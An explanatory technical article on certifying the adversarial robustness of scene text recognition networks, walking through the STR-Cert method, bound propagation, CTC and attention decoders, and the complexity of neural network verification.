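# Certified adversarial robustness of text recognition networks

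## What does it mean to certify a network that reads text?

Scene text recognition turns a photograph of text, usually cropped to a single word, into a string of characters. Banks, businesses and police forces use it to extract information from documents and to read number plates. Neural networks now do most of this work and, as with other networks that classify images, a change to the picture too slight for a person to notice can change their output. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

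A text recogniser might read a string from an image of a word, such as a shop sign, reduced to a grey strip 20 pixels high and 100 pixels wide. If each of the 2,000 pixels can become lighter or darker by up to some small fixed amount, can any combination of changes make the recogniser read a different string? Trying out changes can settle this only by finding one that works, because there are too many to check them all. Even if each pixel had just two permitted values, there would be 2^2000 images to try.

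Certification replaces the trials with a proof, called a certificate, that the output stays the same for every input in a stated region around a given image. A verifier is the algorithm that tries to produce a certificate. The literature also calls certification "verification". In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) present what is, to their knowledge, the first method for certifying text recognisers. The 20 by 100 strip is the input size of their networks.

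Ordinary robustness testing estimates how often a recogniser fails on typical disturbances. *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models* (Siddiqui, Sizikova et al., 2020), for example, measured how many English words two recognisers could still read when the words, rendered in white on black, were partly covered, surrounded by stray symbols or overlaid with random black or white pixels. Such tests cannot rule out failure on a rare, carefully chosen disturbance that nobody sampled, which is what certification is meant to do.

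### Three recognisers

The operations a proof must cover depend on how the network is built. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?*, found that most recognisers of the time fitted a single four-stage pipeline, in which some stages were optional. Two of the three designs that Shao and colleagues certify follow this pipeline and differ only in the last stage.

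The first stage is the rectification module, which straightens curved or slanted text. A small network places points along the upper and lower edges of the word, and a smooth warp maps the area between them onto a rectangle.

A convolutional network then slides small filters across the straightened image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each column of the resulting grid of numbers summarises one region of the image, and the columns run from left to right in the same order as the text, so the network can treat them as a sequence.

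The third stage is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which moves along the sequence one column at a time and carries a memory forward. Three gates, which are multipliers the network recomputes at every step, control how much of the old memory is kept, how much new information is added, and how much of the memory goes into the current output. The memory is useful because a single column is often ambiguous. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) gives the example of "il", whose letters are easier to tell apart by comparing their heights than by looking at each alone. A wide character may also span several columns.

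The last stage, the decoder, turns scores into a string. At each position in its output sequence, called a frame, the network gives a score to every label, where a label is a character or a special token. These raw scores are logits. They can be any real numbers, and only their relative size matters for the choice of label. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

softmax(z)_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

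The results are all positive and add up to 1, and the label with the largest logit also gets the largest probability. The networks in STR-Cert have 42 labels and between 11 and 21 frames, so one image yields several hundred logits.

A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) decoder takes the highest-scoring label at each frame, merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks, where a blank is a label meaning "no character here". In an example from Shi and colleagues, with the blank written as a dash, --hh-e-l-ll-oo-- becomes "hello"; the blank between the two groups of l preserves the double letter. Their network, CRNN, combined convolutional layers, LSTM layers and this decoder, and could learn from word images without anyone marking where each letter stood. Choosing the best label at each frame only approximates finding the most probable string, for which Shi and colleagues knew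 of no tractable method. The certificate therefore concerns the string that this approximate rule outputs, which is also the string a user would see.

The same pipeline can use an **attention decoder**, which predicts the word one label at a time with a second LSTM. Before each step, the decoder computes a weight for every position in the feature sequence, using a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the features, in which positions with large weights dominate. This averaging is called attention. The second LSTM receives the average, the label just predicted and its own previous state, and the decoder repeats these steps until it predicts an end marker. A decoder that feeds each predicted label into the next prediction is called autoregressive.

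Choosing between these two decoders involved a trade-off even before anyone tried to certify them. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, attention scores higher on standard benchmarks in published results, while the CTC network is faster and smaller. In their own tests, the CTC network also handled noise, covered letters and unfamiliar word lengths better. When they trained the attention network on words surrounded by stray symbols, it read "model" as "ode", dropping the outer letters along with the symbols.

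**ViTSTR.** The third design, from *Vision Transformer for Fast and Efficient Scene Text Recognition* (Atienza, 2021), adapts the vision transformer, a network built around attention, to read words in a single stage, with no rectification module or LSTM. ViTSTR cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. The patches then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. In every block, each patch receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and softmax again computes the weights. A final layer produces the labels for all frames in parallel, and an end marker shows where the word stops.

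The certified versions are small. Shao and colleagues trained CTC and attention models with about 500,000 parameters each and a five-block ViTSTR with about 700,000. They judged Atienza's pre-trained ViTSTR models too large for their study. In the comparison by Baek and colleagues, CRNN had 8.3 million parameters and the most accurate combination of modules had 49.6 million. Size was still a concern in 2025, when Ozkan, Maracani and colleagues set out to shrink transformer recognisers in *Efficient and Accurate Scene Text Recognition with Cascaded-Transformers*, because the memory and computing demands of these models limit where they can be deployed. A certificate for a 500,000-parameter model does not apply to a larger model of the same design, because the proof depends on the model's particular weights.

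### The property

Let I be the original image, N the network and D the decoder. The network outputs a table of logits N(I), with one entry N_{t,c}(I) for each frame t and label c, and the decoder turns this table into the string D(N(I)).

The perturbation region S_I is the set of images that the proof has to cover. For a perturbation budget ε it contains every image I' whose pixels all satisfy

|I'_p − I_p| ≤ ε

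This is the L∞ norm, which limits how much any one pixel can change but not how many pixels change. The allowed images form a box with one dimension per pixel. Shao and colleagues define the box slightly more generally, with a separate lower and upper limit for each pixel. Their definition could in principle describe a sticker, by letting the pixels under it take any value and keeping the rest fixed, but their experiments on text allow the same amount of change at every pixel.

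The network is robust at I when

D(N(I')) = D(N(I)) for all I' in S_I.

The equation requires only that the decoded string stay the same, although nearly any change to the image will change the logits. With a CTC decoder, even the highest-scoring label at some frame may change without changing the string, so the proof for a string differs from the proof for a single label. An attention decoder adds another complication because it contains trained layers of its own, which the proof must also cover.

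The right-hand side of the equation is the network's own reading, which may be wrong. If a recogniser reads "STOP" as "STEP" throughout the region, the property holds and a verifier may well prove it. Shao and colleagues therefore try to certify only images that the network already reads correctly.

A certificate for one budget also covers every smaller budget, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. It guarantees nothing for a larger budget or for another photograph of the same sign. A small L∞ budget also does not cover the noise in the psychophysics tests, which could turn a pixel fully black or white.

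### Certificate, counterexample or no answer

An attempt to settle the property for one image can end in three ways. The verifier may find a proof, which certifies the image. Someone may find a counterexample, an image in the region that yields a different string. This disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample and comparing the strings. The attempt may also end with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

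A verifier is **sound** if the property holds for every image it certifies. It is **complete** if, given enough time, it certifies every image for which the property holds. A sound and complete verifier can decide every case, although in practice a time limit may leave some undecided. A sound but **incomplete** verifier never certifies an image that has a counterexample, but it may fail to certify images that have none.

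STR-Cert is sound but incomplete. When it does not certify an image, a harmful perturbation may exist, or the image may be robust and the verifier's estimates too coarse to prove it. The experiments show that the second case occurs. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier on the attention model and on ViTSTR with two versions of the softmax estimates, and the more precise version certified a larger share of images. The networks were the same in both runs, so the additional images were already robust when the less precise version failed to certify them.

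The paper's wording can mislead on this point. One figure shows a word from IC15, a dataset of photographs taken with a head-worn camera, beside a slightly altered copy that the network reads differently. The caption adds that STR-Cert also shows the original is not robust, but the altered copy is what establishes this. The verifier's failure to certify the original is consistent with it but would not by itself have been evidence of a counterexample. Similarly, the paper's procedure for CTC decoders returns "Unsafe" whenever its estimates cannot exclude a change of text. Because the verifier is incomplete, "Unsafe" has to be read as "not proved".

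The share of test images with certificates is a lower limit on the share that is robust. Attacks give an upper limit, because an image with a counterexample is not robust. Images with neither a certificate nor a counterexample remain undecided.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Incomplete verifiers are used because complete ones require much more computation. The reason can be seen even in networks that are much simpler than a text recogniser and have only one kind of non-linear part, the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

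Looking for a counterexample is a reachability problem, which means deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output that meets a given condition. For a recogniser, the inputs are the images in the box, and the condition is that a rival label scores at least as high as the original one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists. The problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer, a single output and limits that apply to each variable separately, as the pixel limits of a perturbation region do.

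The hardness proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, consists of clauses that each join three statements, or their negations, with "or"; the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. Negation is then 1 − x, and the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The sum of these expressions counts the satisfied clauses. Since the inputs of a network are real numbers, the construction also needs a way to exclude values such as 0.4. The expression ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x + δ − 1) provides it: for a small positive δ it equals δ at x = 0 and at x = 1 and nowhere else. The network can reach the output "all clauses satisfied, all inputs 0 or 1" exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for reachability would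 be a fast method for 3SAT.

Katz and colleagues claimed the NP-completeness result in 2017, when they introduced the verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the result but found gaps in the proof. To show that reachability belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and checking it, but they did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. With these signs fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds a suitable input, or shows there is none, in polynomial time. Their conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), had already identified the ReLU neurons as the source of the difficulty. Shao and colleagues cite this version.

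The problem is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs is bounded, but text recognisers have a great many. The layer sizes in STR-Cert imply that the first convolutional layer of the CTC model's feature extractor has 8 × 48 × 32 = 12,288 ReLU neurons, and so 2^12,288 conceivable sign patterns in that layer alone. Real instances can be far easier than this number suggests, because many neurons keep one sign throughout a small region and need no case distinction. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and complete verifiers do solve many practical problems on smaller networks.

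Recent theory suggests that simple restrictions on the network are unlikely to make verification easy. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. A complete verifier must either find a counterexample or prove that the property holds for every input. These are complementary problems, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the second is coNP-complete, also at width four.

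The recognisers also use smooth functions, in the gates of the LSTM and the exponentials inside softmax. Unlike ReLU, which is piecewise linear, these do not become linear when signs are fixed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes verification with smooth functions as at least as hard as the ReLU case and its exact complexity as an open question. Verification is also hard under the limited-width fixed- or floating-point arithmetic that actual computers use. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that it is PSPACE-complete when the specification refers to individual bits, and PSPACE contains NP.

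### Bounds in place of exact values

Most incomplete verifiers compute bounds on what the network can output. Randomized smoothing, a different family of methods, certifies a model's majority answer over many noisy copies of the input.

The limits come in two kinds. Call each number that the network computes on the way from pixels to logits a neuron, and write x_j for its value. **Interval bounds** are two constants with

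l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j

for every image in the perturbation region. **Linear bounds** are two linear functions of earlier neurons that lie below and above x_j throughout the region:

Σ a_i x_i + b ≤ x_j ≤ Σ a'_i x_i + b'

where i runs over neurons that come before j. STR-Cert keeps both kinds for every neuron, following DeepPoly, a verifier that Singh and colleagues published in 2019. To show that a label keeps its lead over a rival at some frame, it computes a lower bound on the difference between their two logits. If the bound is above zero, the rival cannot win anywhere in the region.

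Linear bounds can prove robustness in cases where interval bounds cannot. Suppose the logit for the letter O is 3 + x and the logit for the digit 0 is 2 + x, where x depends on the pixels and ranges from −1 to 1. The interval bounds are 2 to 4 for the letter and 1 to 3 for the digit. Because they overlap, a verifier that uses only intervals cannot rule out the digit, and it returns no answer even though the image is robust. Linear bounds keep x in both expressions, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and shows that the letter's logit is always higher by exactly 1.

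## Why is a string harder to certify than a single label?

A classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes gives each picture ten scores. To certify its answer, a verifier has to prove that nine margins, the differences between the winning score and each of the others, stay positive throughout the perturbation region. A text recogniser chooses a winning label at every frame. The networks that Shao and colleagues certified have 42 labels and therefore 41 margins per frame, which makes 451 margins for a network with 11 frames and 861 for one with 21.

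All these margins protect a single string, so failures at different frames can add up. Suppose a verifier can prove all 41 margins at any given frame for 99% of images. For a network with 21 frames, it can then prove every margin for 99% of images if the failures always fall on the same images, but for only 79% if they always fall on different ones.

The effect of a failed margin on the string depends on the decoder. A CTC string may stay the same when one label changes, and a ViTSTR string stays the same if the change comes after the end marker. In an attention decoder, one changed label can alter every later label.

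### Four properties of a string

The property defined so far requires the string to stay exactly the same. Weaker properties are easier to prove and are enough for some applications. Here, w is the string read from the original image and w' is the string read from a perturbed one. The last column of the table shows which properties still hold if some perturbation can turn "fly" into "ly".

| Property | Condition for every image in the region | If "fly" can become "ly" |
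|---|---|---|
| Exact string | w' = w | fails |
| Individual character | w' has the same character as w at position i | fails at all three positions |
| Output length | w' has at most K characters | holds for K = 3 |
| Edit distance | at most k edits turn w into w' | holds for k = 1 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It is a common way to score text recognisers, and some certificates based on random sampling bound it directly.

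A certificate for the exact string implies the other three properties, as long as K is at least the length of the original. A cap of k edits also keeps the length within k characters of the original. The reverse does not hold, because "fly" and "cat" have the same length but are three edits apart.

Certifying characters by position is strict, because losing the first letter shifts all the others. A three-letter word read as "ly" is then wrong at every position, even though two of its letters are still there. A certificate for the first few characters avoids this problem, because errors later in the word cannot shift them.

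Shao and colleagues certify the exact string. This is the right choice for a number plate or an amount of money, where one wrong character makes the reading useless.

### Which label changes leave a CTC string intact?

In this report, a path is the sequence of winning labels, one per frame, and the collapse map is the CTC rule that turns a path into a string.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the map with the ten-frame path -ff-l-yy--, which decodes to "fly", as do many other paths. *Towards using context-dependent symbols in CTC without state-tying decision trees* (Chorowski, Lancucki and colleagues, 2019), a speech recognition paper, describes all the paths for a given string with one pattern. For "fly", the pattern is one or more f's, then one or more l's, then one or more y's, with any number of blanks before, between and after these three runs of letters. Three of the ten frames must go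 to the three letters, and the other seven can be divided in any way among the three runs of letters and the four runs of blanks. This gives 1,716 paths, out of about 17 quadrillion that 42 labels allow.

The next table shows how much freedom each frame has if all the others keep their labels.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | blank | f | f | blank | l | blank | y | y | blank | blank |
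| Harmless replacements | f | blank | blank | f, l | none | l, y | blank | blank | y | none |

If only one of frames 2 and 3 turns blank, the other still supplies the f, and the string is still "fly". If both turn blank, the path becomes ----l-yy-- and the string becomes "ly". A verifier therefore has to check which changes can occur together, because approving or rejecting each frame separately is not enough.

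Letters that rest on one frame, like the l at frame 5, have no such reserve. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) analyses why CTC training tends to make the blank dominate and the other labels appear in short peaks. A network with this behavior gives most letters only one frame each, so a verifier has to prove all 41 margins at each of these frames.

Double letters add a weak point, because decoding them correctly depends on the blank between them. *Blank Collapse* (2022), a method for speeding up CTC decoding, relies on the fact that greedy decoding can ignore blanks at the start and end of a path and treat a run of blanks as one, but must keep at least one blank between two equal letters. If a single blank separates the two l's in "hello", it is as critical as any letter, because replacing it with an l gives "helo".

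### The certification algorithm for CTC

Shao and colleagues turn these observations into a procedure with four steps.

1. Decode the original image and store the string.
2. At each frame t, start a set M_t with the winning label. Add every other label that the verifier cannot prove to score lower throughout the region.
3. If any set has more than three members, stop and return "Unsafe".
4. Otherwise, try every path that takes one label from each set. Return "Unsafe" if any of them decodes to a different string, and "Safe" if none does.

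The procedure is sound because, for any image in the region, the winning label at each frame t belongs to M_t. Step 4 therefore tries that image's path.

Step 3 saves a lot of work, but its proof has a gap. Shao and colleagues argue that a set of four or more labels must contain one that differs from the frame's original label and from the labels on either side. This label would merge with neither neighbour if placed at the frame, so they conclude that it would change the string. They overlook that the label could be the blank, which adds no character and so may leave the string unchanged.

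The rule itself is correct. The following case check and the faster algorithm after it are this reference's own derivations. The check fixes the labels on either side of a frame, treats the edges of the image as blanks, and counts how many labels at the frame can give the same string.

- **The two neighbours are equal.** Every label gives a different string. Between two blanks, a letter adds itself and a blank adds nothing. Between two l's, an l gives "l", a blank gives "ll", and an a gives "lal". Only one label preserves the original string.
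- **One neighbour is blank and the other is a letter.** A blank and a repeat of that letter both add nothing, while any other letter adds itself. At most two labels give the same string.
- **The neighbours are different letters, say f and l.** A blank, an f and an l all give "fl", and any other letter appears between them. At most three labels give the same string.

If the verifier cannot exclude a fourth label, at least one path in step 4 would decode to the wrong string. The printed proof misses the case where the set consists of the blank and three different letters on adjacent frames. Here the blank deletes the middle letter, so the string still changes. The procedure could often stop sooner, since three labels are harmless only between two different letters.

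### A faster check

If every frame has three possible labels, T frames have 3^T paths, which is 177,147 for 11 frames and about 10.5 billion for 21. This number hardly mattered in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. The bounds on the LSTM loosen at every step, so the sets M_t usually grow quickly from left to right and the procedure typically ends at step 3. When it doesn't, there are on the order of 4!, or 24, paths. With tighter bounds, more frames could have two or three possible labels without triggering step 3, and listing all the paths would take a lot of computation.

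There is no need to list them. For a path read from left to right, it is enough to remember how many characters of the original string it has produced and what its last label was. *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (2020) likewise has to keep track of the previous label in order to build the CTC repeat rule into a graph. A further label then has one of three effects:

- A blank, or a repeat of the last label, adds nothing.
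- The next character of the original string extends the match by one.
- Any other letter makes the path fail for good, because the decoder never takes a character back.

Two partial paths with the same count and the same last label behave identically from then on, so the algorithm can treat them as one state. At each frame, it extends every state with every label in M_t. It returns "not certified" if an extension fails, or if a state at the last frame has not produced the whole string. This always gives the same answer as step 4.

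If the verifier can rule out every rival label for "fly" except the blanks at frames 2 and 3, the algorithm finds the problem at frame 5.

| Frame | Possible labels | States: characters matched, last label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | none, blank |
| 2 | f, blank | "f", f; none, blank |
| 3 | f, blank | "f", f; "f", blank; none, blank |
| 4 | blank | "f", blank; none, blank |
| 5 | l | "fl", l; failure, because l cannot come first |

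The number of states stays small however long the word is. If two partial paths reach the same frame with character counts that differ by two or more, completing both with the same remaining labels gives strings of different lengths. The remaining labels add the same number of characters to each path, except that the first of them may merge with the last label of one path and not the other, which changes the difference by only one character. At least one of the completed strings therefore has the wrong length, and the algorithm can stop.

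If the algorithm does not stop, its states have at most two different counts. For each count, the last label is either a blank or the latest character, so there are at most four states. With three labels per frame, the algorithm makes at most 12 extensions at each frame, or 252 over 21 frames. The work grows in proportion to the number of frames, T.

### Robust images that the algorithm rejects

Both versions of the check treat each frame's label as if it could vary independently of the others. But the same image determines all the labels, so some combinations may never occur.

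In a small invented example, a quantity x depends on the pixels and ranges from −1 to 1. The score of f exceeds the blank's by 1 + 2x at frame 2 and by 1 − 2x at frame 3. The blank wins at frame 2 only if x is below −0.5, and at frame 3 only if x is above 0.5. It can't win at both frames for the same image, so the network reads every image in the region as "fly". But because the blank can win at each frame separately, M_2 and M_3 both contain it, and the algorithm tries the path ----l-yy-- and returns "Unsafe".

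The image is robust, but the verifier would not certify it even with the exact range of every margin. Linear bounds could make certification possible here, because x cancels when the two margins are added. Their sum is always 2, so they cannot both be negative. The published algorithm does not include this joint test.

### Decoders that feed labels back

An attention decoder has no collapse map. Its labels are the characters of the string, so changing any label before the end marker changes the text. The decoder also feeds each predicted label into the next step, which complicates verification. As the pixels change gradually, so do the scores, but the winning label jumps from one character to another, and linear bounds approximate such jumps poorly.

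To certify the exact string, the verifier can handle the decoder's dependence on earlier predictions by induction. At the first step, the decoder receives a fixed input in place of an earlier prediction. If the verifier has proved that the labels at steps 1 to t − 1 are the same for every image in the region, then the label that enters step t is constant. The verifier still has to bound the attention-weighted features and the decoder's memory, which both vary with the pixels. If it can show that all 41 margins at step t are positive, the label at step t is also constant, and the verifier can move on to step t + 1. Repeating this through the end marker certifies the whole string.

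*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) discusses how certificates depend on earlier outputs in language models whose training data an attacker has altered. A certificate for one token, the unit of text that such a model predicts, assumes that all earlier tokens are fixed. If the attacker can change one of them, the later certificate is unsound. The paper therefore takes the smallest number of altered training examples that could change any single token as the limit for the whole output. Likewise, an attention decoder's string is certified only up to the smallest perturbation budget among its steps.

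Their results show how quickly protection runs out along a sequence. In one test, 20 copies of the OLMo-1B language model, each tuned on a separate part of the data, voted on every token. Against an attacker who alters one training example, the basic voting certificate covered the first token for 94.64% of prompts, but the certified part of the answer averaged only 6.14 tokens. With nine altered examples, the figures fell to 45.54% and 0.50 tokens.

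If a verifier cannot certify a step, its attempt to prove the exact string fails. It can still try to prove a weaker property, such as a maximum length, but it must branch, following each label that remains possible into the next step, where each may again have several successors. Two candidates at each of ten steps produce 1,024 continuations.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses this approach for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have planted. The method limits the influence of any single document so the set of possible answers stays finite, then certifies the score of the worst answer in the set. Branching is feasible there only because the method changes the decoder to keep the set small.

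### Certifying the length of a caption

A verifier can describe all the branches in a single optimisation problem instead of following them one by one. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) for networks that describe an image in words. They wanted to prove that greedy decoding reaches the end marker within K steps for every image in a perturbation region. An attacker who forces long outputs could waste an online service's computing power or cause errors in later software that expects a short text. The researchers knew of no earlier formal verification method for recurrent networks with variable-length outputs.

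The method is mixed-integer programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The pixel limits and the convolutions are already linear constraints. Each ReLU needs one extra variable, either 0 or 1, to record whether its input is negative or positive.

The new part was the encoding of greedy decoding. Let o_y be the score of word y at some step, l_y a lower bound on that score, and u the highest upper bound among all the words. Each word gets a variable δ_y that is 0 or 1, and the constraints are

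o_max ≥ o_y for every y

o_max ≤ o_y + (u − l_y)(1 − δ_y) for every y

Σ_y δ_y = 1

Exactly one δ_y equals 1. For this word, the second constraint becomes o_max ≤ o_y, which, together with the first, forces o_y to be the highest score. For all other words, the right-hand side is at least u, so the constraint has no effect. The next step of the decoder receives Σ_y δ_y·emb_y, where emb_y is the vector that represents word y. This sum equals the vector of the highest-scoring word and is linear in the variables, so the same construction can be repeated for K steps.

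The program then searches the region for the image that maximises the smallest of K differences, one for each step. Each difference is the highest score among the other words minus the score of the end marker. If the maximum is positive, the solver has found a counterexample, an image for which the end marker never has the highest score. If it is negative, then for every image in the region the end marker has the highest score at some step, and the limit on length holds.

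Wang and colleagues tested this on what is in effect a small text recogniser. Each input image shows one to three handwritten digits side by side on a 28 by 112 pixel canvas, and the correct output is the digits from left to right. The network has four layers for the image, followed by a recurrent decoder with 32 hidden units. It read 91.2% of the test images correctly.

They first attacked the network on 100 images. Output length has no gradient, so the attack lowered the score of the end marker relative to the highest-scoring alternative at each step. With pixel values from −1 to 1, neither this attack nor a random search of 10,000 images per original produced a longer output at budgets of 0.01 or less, but longer outputs did appear at larger budgets. At 0.1, the network's reading of one image changed from 6, 1 to 6, 1, 1. At 0.25, another reading changed from 0, 7, 4 to 0, 1, 4, 3.

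The solver SCIP was given up to 30 minutes per image to prove that no perturbation within the budget makes the output longer than the correct one. It succeeded at small perturbation budgets. As the perturbation budget grew, it ran out of time on more images, and a large proportion of them had neither a proof nor a successful attack.

Wang and colleagues attacked larger models but did not verify them. Show-and-Tell, a captioning network trained on photographs, has an LSTM decoder, whose smooth functions these linear constraints cannot represent exactly. On 500 photographs with a perturbation budget of 0.5, a quarter of the pixel range, the attack produced only one caption longer than 20 words. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the network's strong bias towards captions of the usual length and to LSTM gates stuck near their extreme values. A translation network was much easier to disturb,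 and random changes to a six-token input led to an output of 312 tokens.

A proof that limits the length of a text recogniser's output does not rule out misreadings. For example, the output could change from 0, 7, 4 to 0, 1, 4 and stay within the limit. Proving the exact string is simpler in one way, because the induction makes every label that the decoder feeds back a constant, so the variables δ_y are unnecessary. The length property needs them because many different strings satisfy it, and the verifier has to account for all of them.

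### Decoders that predict all labels at once

ViTSTR has no feedback between frames, so the verifier can examine them in any order. It has to check only the frames that hold the characters and the end marker. For "STOP" these are five frames with 205 margins, even if the network has 21 frames and 861 margins in total. The attention decoder also requires 205 margins, but the CTC procedure examines every frame, however short the word is.

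The verifier must also prove that the end marker comes in the right place. If another label could outscore it after "STOP", the reading would continue into frames that the verifier has not checked. If the end marker could outscore the O, the reading would shrink to "ST".

The frame-by-frame test fits this decoder better than it fits CTC. As Shao and colleagues point out, any change of label before the end marker changes the text. The string is therefore robust exactly when every label up to and including the end marker stays constant, so testing the frames separately loses only the certificates that the bounds are too loose to prove. The drawback is that the decoder tolerates no label errors, while CTC can lose one of the two f's in -ff-l-yy-- without changing the text.

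### Decoding rules that these certificates do not cover

All these proofs concern greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring label at each frame or step. Many systems choose the text in other ways, and a certificate for the greedy string may not apply to them.

**Beam search** keeps several promising partial strings and compares their total scores. For CTC, it can add up the probabilities of different paths that give the same string. For example, an output might have two frames and only two labels, the letter "a" and the blank, with the blank at a probability of 0.72 in each frame. The empty string, which requires two blanks, is then the most probable, at about 0.52. If a perturbation lowers the blank's probability to 0.70 in both frames, the empty string falls to 0.49, and the other three paths, which all decode to "a", total 0.51. The blank is still the more probable label in each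 frame, so the greedy output is unchanged and a verifier could certify it, but a beam search that counts all four paths would now return "a".

A lexicon restricts the output to a list of known words. If the system decodes greedily and then replaces the result with the nearest listed word, the certificate still holds, because the same string always leads to the same word. The system may be more robust than the certificate shows, since a faulty "flv" could also be corrected to "fly". If the system instead uses the network's scores to choose among the listed words, the proof no longer applies, because the scores can change while the greedy string stays the same. Shao and colleagues used no lexicon.

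**A language model** favours strings that are likely in the language. *Finstreder* (2022), a system that interprets spoken commands, combines the CTC scores with a graph of permitted sentences and selects the best-scoring path. The choice of language model can affect accuracy considerably. For the same type of CTC speech network, Chorowski and colleagues report a word error rate of 8.7% with a bigram language model, which uses pairs of words, and 6.6% with a trigram model, which uses groups of three. To certify such a system, a verifier would have to show that the combined score of the chosen string stays ahead of every rival string's, and the number of rivals grows exponentially with length.

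**Sampling**, which is common in language models, draws each label at random according to its probability. The same input can give different outputs even without a perturbation, so there is no single string to certify. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) instead computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the output meets a given condition. It does this by unrolling the generation token by token into a Markov chain, a network of states linked by probabilities.

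## How are bounds computed through convolutions and image straightening?

STR-Cert computes bounds layer by layer, from the pixels to the logits, using the method behind DeepPoly. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) applied DeepPoly to image classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden neurons. According to Shao and colleagues, DeepPoly is algorithmically equivalent to CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018. CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues (2019), developed the approach further for convolutional networks with general activation functions.

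### Convolutions and ReLUs

Convolution is easy to bound because it is linear. Each output is a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter, plus a constant. A linear function is its own lower and upper bound, so the verifier loses no precision at this step. In the first layer of the CTC model's feature extractor, a filter covers 6 × 6 = 36 pixels. Written as a matrix, this layer has 12,288 rows and 2,000 columns, with at most 36 non-zero entries in each row.

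The next step is a ReLU. Suppose its input x lies between l and u for every image in the region. There are three cases:

- **u ≤ 0.** The output is always 0.
- **l ≥ 0.** The output is always x.
- **l < 0 < u.** The graph bends inside the range, so the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph and has the formula u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower line is λx, where any slope λ from 0 to 1 is valid.

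Only the third case loses precision. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 if u ≤ −l and to 1 otherwise, because this choice leaves the smaller area between the lines.

Small budgets keep most neurons out of the third case. If the absolute weights of a first-layer filter add up to 5, a budget of 0.001 can change its output by at most 0.005. A ReLU after that filter loosens the bounds only if its input on the original image lies within 0.005 of zero. Deeper in the network, the ranges widen and more of them cross zero.

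Both 0 and x are valid lower bounds in the third case, and keeping both would give a tighter bound. Singh and colleagues keep only one because a sum of p such neurons with positive weights would otherwise have 2^p lower bounds, and a filter in the second convolutional layer of the CTC model covers 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 neurons.

### Backsubstitution on a small network

To bound a neuron deep in the network, the verifier replaces each neuron in its formula with a linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, and repeats this until only pixels remain. For an upper bound, it uses a neuron's upper linear bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower linear bound if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

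Singh and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. One neuron in their example computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2. Adding these intervals gives an upper bound of 4 for y. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper lines are

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

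When the verifier adds them, x₂ cancels:

y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches whenever x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, both ReLUs output 1, while both upper lines are at 1.5. The interval bound is looser because it allows both ReLUs to output 2 at once, although the first can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1.

The same cancellation also tightens the bounds on margins. In the rest of the example, one output is y + z + 1 and the other is z, where z is another ReLU neuron. Separate interval bounds on the outputs give a difference between −1 and 5.5, while backsubstitution on the difference gives a range from 1 to 4, so the first output is always larger.

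Bounding a single neuron takes on the order of n²L operations, where L is the number of layers and n is the size of the largest one. A neuron in the second convolutional layer of the CTC model already depends on a patch of 14 × 14 pixels in the straightened image, and the patch grows with every layer. Singh and colleagues point out that a verifier can save time by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the intervals there, but the resulting bounds are less precise.

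A proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the floating-point numbers a computer uses, so DeepPoly rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

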